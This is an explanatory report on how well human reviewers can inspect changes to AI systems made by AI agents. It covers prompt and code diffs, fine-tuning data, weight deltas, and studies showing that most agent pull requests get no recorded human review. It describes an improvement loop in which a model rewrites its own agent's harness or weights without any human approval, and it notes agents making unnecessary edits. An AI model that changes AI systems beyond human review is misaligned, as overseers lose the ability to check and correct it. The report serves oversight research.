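# What code diffs, research notes and weight deltas reveal to human reviewers of AI-made changes

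## The records a change to an AI system leaves behind

An AI system is software built around one or more trained models. For as long as people use it, its developers keep repairing its code, rewording its instructions and retraining its models. AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions such as editing files and running commands) now make some of these changes too, sometimes to another AI system or to their own successor. Every change leaves a record, which may be two edited lines of text, a file of training examples or a block of several million numbers, and human reviewers judge the change from that record.

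### What an AI system consists of

Laws, standards and company documents use the words "model" and "system" inconsistently. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, then proposed a definition of each term. They define a model as the trained parameters together with their architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

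A language model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of connected nodes. Nearly all of its parameters are weights, each of which is the strength of one connection. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly over many examples until the outputs improve. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment, which for an 8-billion-parameter model means eight billion numbers.

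A developer who wants different behaviour can work in four places:

- the program code around the model, often called the harness or scaffold, which passes messages to the model, runs its tools and picks the answer out of its output;
- the configuration, meaning settings and instructions that alter behaviour without new program logic;
- the training data and reward signals, from which the model learns;
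- the weights themselves, which training changes.

The most important piece of configuration is usually the system prompt, a standing text that the system places before every conversation. Configuration also includes numerical settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Sun and colleagues treat both the prompt and these settings as outside the model. They place training data within the model's scope because it shapes the parameters, but they treat documents that the system looks up while running as part of the system.

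In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed both the configuration and the code of its programming agent, Claude Code. It first changed the configuration by lowering the default reasoning effort from "high" to "medium", according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Three weeks later it shipped new code meant to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

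### One change made in four places

Suppose an assistant gives answers that are too long, and its developer wants shorter ones.

The quickest remedy is to edit the system prompt. The record is a diff, a line-by-line listing of what someone added to a text file and removed from it. By convention a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```
  You are a support assistant for a software company.
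- Answer each question fully, with background where it helps.
+ Answer each question in at most 100 words.
```

Anthropic made a change of this kind on April 16, 2026, when it added two sentences, 22 words in all, to Claude Code's system prompt. They capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed them four days later.

Diffs between whole versions of a prompt are longer, but a person can still read one in a single sitting. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared two versions of Claude Code and counted 7 lines added to the system prompt and 26 removed, which shortened it from 188 lines to 169. The descriptions of the agent's tools, which are configured separately, gained 70 lines and lost 88. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) loaded the published prompts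 for Anthropic's chat assistant into Git, a version-control program, and compared them. The differences included a new instruction to keep responses focused and concise.

Instead of changing the prompt, the developer could add a function of about a dozen lines that counts the words in each reply, sends any reply over 100 words back to the model with a request to shorten it, and delivers the second version. This also leaves a diff, but the reader now has to follow the code's logic to work out, for instance, what happens if the second version is also too long.

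Most software teams submit such a diff in a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a description, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main copy of the code. Google describes a typical process for its own code. Reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, and the author may then commit the change if all comments are resolved and the required approvals are in.

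A developer can achieve the same end less directly by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. A model can write the data. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer puts an instruction in a model's system prompt, collects its replies to many requests, and fine-tunes on the requests and replies so that the trained model behaves as instructed. For the brief assistant, the instruction would be the 100-word limit. One of the paper's experiments used 100 generated texts for each fine-tuned model. A hundred questions of 20 words, with answers of at most 100 words, would make a file of up to 12,000 words, the length of a long magazine article. The record of the change is the new file, or a diff that lists every example as an added line.

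Reinforcement learning is another form of training, and it doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Here the developer might award a point for a correct answer and deduct a little for each word over 100. The developer then writes only a few lines of scoring code, and the attempts the model trained on survive only if someone logs them.

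Each form of training produces a new set of weights. Subtracting the old weights from the new gives the weight delta. If training changes every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model, the delta has eight billion entries. Developers often avoid storing such a large delta by using a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves the original weights frozen and stores the delta as the product of two thin matrices. The width of these matrices is called the rank.

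Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, trained one such adapter on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. Their adapter has rank 16 and holds 43.6 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter on the same model holds 21.8 million, spread over 252 blocks of weights, seven in each of 36 layers. They trained the larger adapter for a different purpose, but an adapter's size depends only on its rank and the blocks it attaches to.

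The four records can all be measured in bytes, since a character of plain English text takes one byte of storage and a weight commonly takes two. The first three sizes below are from the invented example, and the last is the size of Swadha and colleagues' adapter.

| Place of the change | What the developer does | Record | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Rewords one line of the system prompt | Diff of two lines | 100 bytes |
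| Code | Adds a function that has long replies shortened | Diff of a dozen lines | 500 bytes |
| Training data | Adds 100 questions with short answers | Data file of up to 12,000 words | 70,000 bytes |
| Weights | Trains a rank-16 adapter on those answers | Adapter file of 43.6 million numbers | 87,000,000 bytes |

The adapter is only about 0.5% of the size of the model it modifies, but a person who looked at each of its numbers for one second would need more than 500 days, without breaks, to get through them all.

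### How one record produces the next

Code and data produce weights, so the records form a chain. In the training version of the example, the wish for brevity is written out only at the start of the chain, in the instruction that made a model write short answers. The data file contains those answers but no mention of a limit, and the adapter contains numbers that training derived from the answers.

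Goel and colleagues built this kind of gap into the experiment with 100 texts. They invented a headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and had a model write 100 different news stories around it without including the headline in any of them. An adapter trained on the stories still learned about the event. Swadha and colleagues draw a related distinction for "skills", the instruction documents that developers write for agents and increasingly turn into adapters to save space in the prompt. Some adapters learn to recite the document, while others learn only from answers that the document influenced, so the document's wording appears in no training target. Swadha and colleagues describe the second case as the common one in practice.

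A reviewer may therefore have some of these records but not others. Developers often do not publish their fine-tuning data, as Goel and colleagues note, and published data can be too large to work with directly. An adapter is also of little use without the checkpoint it was made for, since its numbers are corrections to that checkpoint's weights.

The more readable records also have gaps. Anthropic publishes its chat assistant's system prompts, but Willison found that the published text left out the tool descriptions that the model also receives. In another post, Willison described more instructions missing from the published core prompt, including some on memory and web search, which the system adds depending on the features in use.

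When a colleague reviews a pull request that changes a scoring rule or adds training examples, the resulting weights do not exist yet, so the colleague has to approve or reject the change before anyone can examine its effect.

### What a reviewer needs to find out

Engineers worked out what a record of a change should contain long before AI systems began writing such records. Google's *Writing good CL descriptions* (a CL, or changelist, is roughly Google's equivalent of a pull request) asks every author to explain what the change is. It also asks why they are making it, because source code may reveal what software does but not why it exists. It extends the same advice, as far as possible, to changes that tools generate. *Git Commit Messages*, a guide from the database company Cockroach Labs, also asks whether a reviewer can confirm that the change works as intended, and how it will affect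 people who use the code.

Together, these guides give a reviewer three questions: what changed, what will the change do, and why was it made? From here on, inspectability means how much a reviewer can learn from a record about these three things for the time spent on it. The definition includes time because a reviewer with unlimited hours and computing power could test almost any change at length, but few reviewers have either.

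A reviewer can read the edited line in the system prompt and see exactly what changed within seconds. The line also strongly suggests what the change will do, since the model will probably write less, but the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model will keep to the limit or what it will leave out to do so. The line does not show why someone made the change. Users may have complained, or long answers may have cost too much. A reviewer can learn the reason only from a written rationale, which is any text that explains what a change does or why someone made it, such as a pull request description, a code comment or a research note.

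A weight delta shows exactly how much each weight changed, and anyone who has both checkpoints can compute it by subtracting one from the other. But a reviewer wants to know how the assistant's behavior changed, for example that it now answers in fewer words, and no entry in the delta corresponds to that change.

### Which changes count as AI-made

The term "AI-made" covers a wide range. At one end, a developer asks a coding agent to make an AI system's answers shorter. The agent edits the prompt or writes the function, drafts a description and opens a pull request, which a person reads and approves. The files look like a human colleague's work, but the agent wrote both the change and the explanation of it.

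At the other end, no person wrote the change and perhaps no person read it. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such changes. People supply a task description and an automatic check on the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the first version of an agent, which then attempts the task. The same model, now in the role of "Feedback-Agent", reads the agent's source code, its scores and a log of every prompt, reply and tool call. It then either rewrites the harness, which includes the system prompt, or trains the weights by reinforcement learning. The altered agent tries the task again, and the Feedback-Agent uses the new log to make its next decision. A cycle like this, in which AI output changes an AI system whose output informs the next change, is an improvement loop.

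A harness step produces the source code of the next agent and a written improvement report containing an analysis and the proposed changes. A weight step produces a rank-32 LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open model roughly fifteen times the size of the one in the brief-answers example. People can open any of these files afterwards, but no step requires a person's approval, and the loop runs until it reaches its step limit.

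## What reviewers find in code and configuration diffs

People reviewed each other's code long before AI agents wrote any. In 1976 Fagan formalised the practice as the code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Most teams now use a lighter form called modern code review, where one or a few colleagues read a diff in a software tool and comment on individual lines. Researchers have watched such reviews, sorted the comments and followed the code afterwards, providing direct evidence of what reviewers notice in a diff and some evidence of what they miss.

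### A review, step by step

In the brief-answers example, the developer could add a function that has long replies shortened. Written in the programming language Python, the diff might look like this:

```
+ LIMIT = 100
+
+ def shorten(reply, model):
+     if len(reply.split()) <= LIMIT:
+         return reply
+     request = "Shorten this to 100 words: " + reply
+     return model.ask(request)
+
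  def answer(question, model):
      reply = model.ask(question)
-     return reply
+     return shorten(reply, model)
```

Not every reviewer starts with the pull request's description. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers and testers in 16 product teams review real changes. Some read the description thoroughly, while others went straight to a particular file. People who knew the files often skipped the description. Those who began with it took noticeably longer to write their first comment, and some of their comments asked why the author had made the change. A few developers distrusted descriptions because an author can mention one change and make several.

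The changed lines in the diff above use `split` to cut the reply into words and `len` to count them. The function returns replies of 100 words or fewer unchanged and sends longer ones back to the model. A careful reader will also notice that the code doesn't count the words in the second version, so a "shortened" reply of 130 words would go out to the user.

The reviewer then has to find out which other parts of the program call `answer` and what they do with the result. A diff shows only a few unchanged lines around each edit, so this means opening other files. One developer told Bacchelli and Bird that a small change in unfamiliar code often requires reading much more code than the change itself. In their survey of 873 programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files take them longer to review.

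Reviewers usually get test results during the review. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Many projects run all their tests automatically on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration. A test of `shorten` could supply a 101-word reply and a stand-in for the model that always returns the same short sentence, then check that `shorten` returns that sentence. The test would finish in well under a second. Some of the Microsoft reviewers also tried to run the changed code themselves, and 20% to 40% of the time they went to talk to the author in person.

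A reviewer can learn this much from a dozen lines because code can largely be understood where it appears. The function has a name, so the reviewer can search for every use of it. `LIMIT` is defined once, just above the line that uses it. `len` counts the same way on every run and in every Python program, so the reviewer can tell what that line does without knowing the rest of the system.

Even so, reading code properly is slow. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) includes reviews by 87 students on a software quality course. The students prepared for an average of 88 minutes, and the code averaged 188 lines, or about two lines a minute.

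### Where local reading fails

Suppose another file in the system reads a ticket number from the last line of every reply. Once `shorten` is in place, the model may drop that line to save words, which would break the ticketing code. Each piece of code looks correct by itself, so the reviewer will find the fault only if they know about the ticketing code or search for it.

Omissions are hard to spot for a related reason: the reader has to notice that something is missing. The new function makes a second request to the model but does not handle a failure of that request. Reviewers do catch small gaps of this sort. Most of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said the faults they found were mainly logic errors, where the author had not considered a particular case. A missing feature is harder to spot in a diff because the reader must compare the code with a plan that may be written elsewhere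 or not at all.

Concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and share data, causes a third problem. If the `model` object in the example keeps a single conversation history while the system serves two users at once, one user's long reply could end up in the other user's conversation. The fault depends on how two runs of the code interleave, so a reviewer who reads the lines in order may miss it, and a test that runs one request at a time will pass.

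Mäntylä and Lassenius have some evidence on these limits. Their category of "larger defects" covers problems that cannot be pinned to a small set of lines, such as unfinished features and faults in parts of the application outside the review. Professional reviewers found some of these, so knowledge of the wider system can partly make up for what the diff leaves out. The students found none, probably because their programs were small. Neither group found a concurrency fault, but none of the code they reviewed ran in parallel, so the study cannot show how well people spot them.

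Two other kinds of line matter in AI systems. An edit to the code that computes a reward signal may be clear, but it has its effect only through later training. The last line of `shorten` calls a model, and the reviewer can read the request but can't tell from the code what the model will return.

### What reviewers look for and what they find

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey of 873 programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, making it the most common choice. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning changes to qualities such as readability and consistency that do not affect correctness.

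Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments from 200 randomly chosen discussions into categories. The largest group, 29%, proposed code improvements, and the second largest consisted of questions and answers about what a change did and why. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments (14%). Of those, 65 concerned logic errors, mostly simple ones, and only five concerned security. One senior developer said he had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

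Bacchelli and Bird argue that reviewers often miss deeper faults because they do not understand the change well enough. Programmers in the survey rated finding defects as the task that needs the most understanding, well ahead of improving the code. 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, and many described that feedback as deeper and more likely to point out subtle faults. These are the programmers' impressions, but they fit the comments that Bacchelli and Bird counted.

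Mäntylä and Lassenius had already reached a similar result with a different method. They observed nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software and collected the results of 23 student reviews, for 759 findings in all. They counted any shortfall in quality that the reviewers agreed on. About 75% of the findings were what they call evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or change but do not alter what the program does. Functional defects, which can make the program fail, made up about 20% of the findings in the company and 13% among the students. When Mäntylä could not tell which kind a finding was, he recorded it as functional, so the true share of functional defects may be lower. But the programmers had tested their code before the review and had presumably removed the most obvious failures.

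Review comments are an imperfect measure, since an author can ignore them. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore classified the edits that authors made between submitting their code and getting it accepted. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code, the study found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a software quality tool, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation package. Over 1,400 edits from these two projects divided in the same way, with about 75% concerning maintainability and 25% function. One edit in five changed a code comment, and one in ten changed a name. Authors discarded 7% to 35% of the review comments, and 10% to 22% of the edits were not prompted by a written comment.

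Beller and colleagues also found that the number of edits did not depend on who the reviewer was. This may be compatible with what the Microsoft programmers said about familiarity, despite the apparent conflict. An expert could ask for as many edits as a newcomer but better ones, and there may have been few newcomers to compare, since one project had only five active reviewers and the other had 13.

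The 75:25 split covers only what reviewers found, so it can't show what share of the bugs they missed. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of the defects in a product. *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two* (Bavota and Russo, 2015) summarises earlier research in which parts of a program tended to need fewer fixes after release if people had reviewed a large share of the changes to them. That is a correlation, and teams that review everything may be careful in other ways too.

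This evidence suggests that a reviewer who reads the code diff for a change to an AI system will usually learn what changed and often improve how the code is written. Whether they also foresee the change's effect depends a great deal on how well they know the surrounding code.

### When an agent wrote the code

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, examined what reviewers say about agents' code, using 19,450 comments on specific lines in 3,177 pull requests from public GitHub projects. Five agents wrote the pull requests: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers used software that groups texts by topic, and then a language model, to help identify 12 themes. A second language model assigned one theme to each comment. Its labels matched a human annotator's for 79% of a sample of 571 comments.

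After removing unusable labels, Haider and Zimmermann had 19,007 comments, which divided as follows.

| Theme of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness, logic and new features | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundant code | 14% |
| Documentation and logs | 11.4% |
| Styling and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or reverting an edit | 10% |
| Tests | just over 5% |
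| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security, safety and reliability | 2.9% |
| Build, configuration and default behaviour | 2.5% |
| Performance | nearly 1% |
| Automated build and deployment workflows | 0.6% |
| Command-line tools | rare |

The top theme's 38.5% can't be compared directly with the 14% of comments on defects at Microsoft to show that agents make more mistakes, because the theme also covers suggestions about how to build a new feature. Haider and Zimmermann also describe no step that removes comments by automated reviewers, so some of the 19,007 may not have come from people. The "undo" theme is more distinctive. In one comment in ten, reviewers asked for something to be restored or dropped, and Haider and Zimmermann connect such comments with unnecessary edits by agents.

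They also compared 2,035 pull requests that the projects accepted with 483 that closed without a merge. Security was the main theme of 5.6% of the rejected pull requests and 3.1% of the accepted ones, while documentation was the main theme of 6.4% and 12.5%. Reviewers may ask for better documentation once they have decided they want a change, whereas a security problem can lead them to reject it. But some of the rejected pull requests closed for reasons unrelated to quality, and the researchers did not correct for making multiple comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

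Reviewers seem to ask agents fewer questions. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), comments that seek or give understanding make up 31% of what human reviewers write about human code and 17% of what they write about agents' code. Comments that say what to do without asking anything or naming a weakness make up 11.7% for human code and 32.6% for agents' code. Agents' changes may be easier to follow, or reviewers may see less point in asking a program for its reasons. Either way, a smaller share of the comments on agents' code addresses why the change exists, which Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees considered the hardest thing to work out.

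*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and found that the agents' pull requests typically touched fewer files and deleted fewer lines, which should make local reading easier. The paper also reports that agents' pull requests contained fewer commits (saved steps), but by its own totals the agents averaged 18 commits per pull request and people fewer than five. Either a minority of very long agent pull requests raises the average or something is wrong with the counts.

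Automated tests filter out many AI-made changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 agent pull requests and found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. A manual reading of 600 rejected pull requests found that 99 had broken an automated build or test and that reviewers had judged the code incorrect or incomplete in 34. Another 142 duplicated other work, which a reviewer cannot recognise from the diff alone.

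Problems that get past all these checks show up later as repairs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from the same five agents for 30 days. They looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited at least one of the same files. Editing the same file does not prove that the later change repairs the earlier one, so two of the researchers judged a sample of the pairs by hand and a language model judged the rest. A researcher rechecked the model's verdicts and found that 90% of the fixes it had identified were genuine.

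Among 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% a confirmed one. In a shared period chosen for a fair comparison with people, 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Half of the fixes came within the first week.

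These percentages are minimums because the method misses fixes that took longer than 30 days or were made in a different file. A reader of the diff is also most likely to overlook faults whose effects appear in other files. Not every fix reflects a reviewer's mistake, since many agent pull requests merge with no recorded human review.

Review time and the number of review items only weakly indicated which agent pull requests would later need a fix. Those that did had spent slightly less time in review and attracted slightly fewer comments and other review items. But when Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, the link with review time disappeared, and those needing a fix had attracted more review items, not fewer. The number of commits was the clearest sign. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had 6.1 times the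 odds of needing a fix, which suggests that difficult changes were often left slightly incomplete.

The code itself holds a little more information. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Shihab of how long agents' code survives after a merge. It found that people and agents modify this code less often than human code, but when they do, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. A statistical model that read the code changes could also predict, to some extent, which ones would need later modification. Given one change that was later modified and one that was not, it would pick the modified one 67.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same paper cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems that automatic code checkers can detect were still in the latest version of the software.

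*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that their willingness to review an agent's pull request depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject agents' pull requests on principle. The paper separates this "reviewability" from correctness, because a correct change can be very hard to review if nobody explains it. Even with a polished description and passing tests, a generated diff may leave the reviewer to work out the rest of what they need to know.

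### Prompts and settings

A configuration change, such as the edited line in the brief-answers prompt, is easier to read than code, but its effect is harder to predict. A Python interpreter executes `len` the same way every time, whereas a model has no fixed procedure for following an instruction written in English, and a later version of the model may respond to the same instruction differently.

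A line's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose another line, 150 lines further down, tells the assistant always to list every step of a repair, and some repairs can't be described in 100 words. A programming language has definite rules for which of two conflicting instructions takes effect, but a prompt doesn't, so the developer has to run it to see whether the model cuts steps, ignores the limit or does something else.

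To test the new line, a developer runs both versions of the prompt on the same questions and compares the answers. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a few good ones prove little. If the new line makes the assistant leave out an important warning in one reply out of 100, a developer who reads 100 test replies has a 37% chance of seeing no such reply (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 replies, the chance falls to 5%.

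Small changes in an existing error rate take far more work to detect. Suppose the assistant answers wrongly 5% of the time under the old prompt and 6% of the time under the new one. A developer would need roughly 8,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Software can produce and score that many answers, but it scores only the qualities that someone has thought to measure.

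Research on code review barely covers prompts. The classic studies predate them, and none of Haider and Zimmermann's 12 themes includes them. Findings on older forms of configuration are discouraging. The reviewers Mäntylä and Lassenius studied found no faults in supporting systems, libraries or their settings, and the two researchers considered it very unlikely that anyone would detect such faults by reading code. In Haider and Zimmermann's data, build and configuration problems were the main theme of 3.1% of rejected agent pull requests and 1.6% of accepted ones. These problems are rarely the main theme, but they may strongly affect the decision when they are.

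A prompt can also change when nobody edits its text. Willison found that Anthropic's chat assistant receives extra instructions depending on which features are in use, so some code decides what to include. If an agent edits that code, the diff may show one altered condition and no prompt text, while the model receives a paragraph it did not receive before. To judge the edit, a reviewer needs the complete prompt the model receives before and after the change, and an ordinary pull request contains neither.

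A diff can be very short. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort by changing a single value and set word limits in two sentences. A reviewer could have predicted shorter messages from those sentences, but would have had to test the agent on programming tasks to learn whether it still programmed as well under the limits.

A text edit is easy to reverse because the diff contains everything needed to restore the old version, but finding out which edit to reverse can take longer. When several changes are made within weeks of one another, as Anthropic's were, a developer who sees worse answers has to separate their effects, for instance by reversing one change at a time and rerunning the same tasks.

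## How much AI-written code people actually read

For most of the changes that AI agents proposed to popular public projects in 2025, no person left any sign of having opened the diff. Researchers can't watch people read at this scale, so they count the comments, approvals and requests for changes that reviewers leave on GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. These counts can be too low, since a maintainer may study a change closely and merge it without a word, or too high, since a reviewer may type "looks good to me" without opening a file.

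### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from public projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, which researchers treat as a rough measure of popularity). They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them. Another 22.7% had comments only from automated reviewers, which are AI programs that read and comment on diffs. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16% or so. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues repeat the 61.4% figure as the share without human review, but it leaves out the pull requests that had only automated comments.

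The 61.4% figure depends heavily on which projects are included. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects for which they had both agent and human pull requests, the two groups fared similarly.

| Recorded review | All agent pull requests | Agent pull requests, shared projects | Human pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Automated reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
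| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Subtracting the shared projects from the total shows that, in the rest, about 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review and only 10% had any human participation. Some of these remaining projects may belong to a single developer with no colleague to ask for a review, though Duma and colleagues did not test this. In the shared projects, where both people and agents contribute, a person is about as likely to comment on an agent's change as on a colleague's, and most changes of either kind get no human comment.

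Human comments on agents' and people's pull requests differ more in content than in frequency. Of the 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests, 28% instructed an agent, for example to fix a failed check. Duma and colleagues call this steering. Another 7% were commands to other automatic tools. The researchers count the remaining 65% as direct human review, but this includes comments such as "thanks" and requests to merge, because their annotators often disagreed about which comments were evaluation and which were housekeeping. In the shared projects, steering made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes and under 2% of those on people's changes. A developer can tell an agent to fix a failed test without reading the code, so a pull request with several human comments may still contain code that no person has read.

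### Time to a decision

Nobody can have spent longer reviewing a pull request before the decision than it stayed open. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) measured the time from opening to merge or closure for agent pull requests in the same dataset. The median was under one hour for OpenAI Codex, nine hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. The means were longer, at about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two, because a minority of pull requests stayed open for days.

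An hour is enough to read a small diff, and a developer who asked Codex for a change may have looked at it before the pull request existed. Projects also merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's, so its speed may partly reflect easier tasks or developers who had already decided to accept the result. The dataset does not distinguish agents that acted on their own from agents that a developer had just instructed.

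Both papers cover 33,596 agent pull requests from this dataset, so their results can be combined. Projects merged 71.5% of the pull requests, and people visibly took part in 15.9%. Even if every pull request with human participation was merged, more than three-quarters of the merged ones had no recorded comment from a person.

When an agent's merged change later needs a fix, an agent usually writes it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, while people opened 27.4%. In about three-quarters of the agents' own fixes, agents also wrote every commit added between the first version and the merge.

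Evidence on whether this light review lets more faults through is mixed. The higher odds of a follow-up fix for agents' merges suggest that it might. But Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from popular Python projects and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. They looked for the commits that caused bugs rather than for later fixes, and the two methods can give different results for the same project.

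### Has human review increased since?

The 61.4% figure comes from an early period, when several of the agents had only just come out. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a subset of the same dataset, whose agent pull requests run from December 2024 to July 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers a different collection of public projects over a longer period. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the steady rate for human pull requests. The researchers interpret this to mean that people were at first willing to merge agents' output unchecked, but later began to review it as usual.

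Project rules may have helped. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person to be involved.

Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about their own trend. They note that Yu and colleagues found the opposite when they followed individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests now get a human reviewer but each reviewer does less.

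A bigger difficulty is deciding who counts as a reviewer. When a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it, this could count as independent review, because the developer didn't write the code, or as an author approving their own work, because the change was the developer's idea. Agarwal and colleagues report that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the comparable figure for human pull requests is 21.5%. Agents' changes received independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not. For changes to AI systems, I would put more weight on the count that excludes that developer, because the person who requested a change is poorly placed to notice that the request itself was a mistake.

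### A company that set out to double its output

Public projects depend largely on whoever chooses to review, while a company can assign and pay reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized business software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

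The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Some of this increase may not have come from AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. Their main estimate, which controls for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

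The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. As each reviewer's load roughly doubled, the way the company reviewed code also changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
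| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so if the earlier shares hold for early 2025, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that passed without a written human comment about quadrupled.

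In April 2026 the average developer changed about 12,500 lines a month, up from about 5,200. The students in the 2009 review study read about two lines a minute when preparing. At that pace, reading every changed line carefully once would take each developer about 104 hours a month, well over half of a normal working month, compared with 44 hours before. Professionals who read five times as fast would still need 21 hours each.

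Outcomes for the code barely changed afterwards. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general, not just with repairs.

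He and colleagues treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A steady merge rate means little once reviewers approve changes more readily. Counts of reverts and quick fixes also exclude service failures, faults that surface months later and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

They describe their effects as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because conditions at the company were unusually favourable. It did not limit spending on AI tools, encouraged people to experiment and had many new code repositories. The gain from adopting AI was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

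### When people do look more closely

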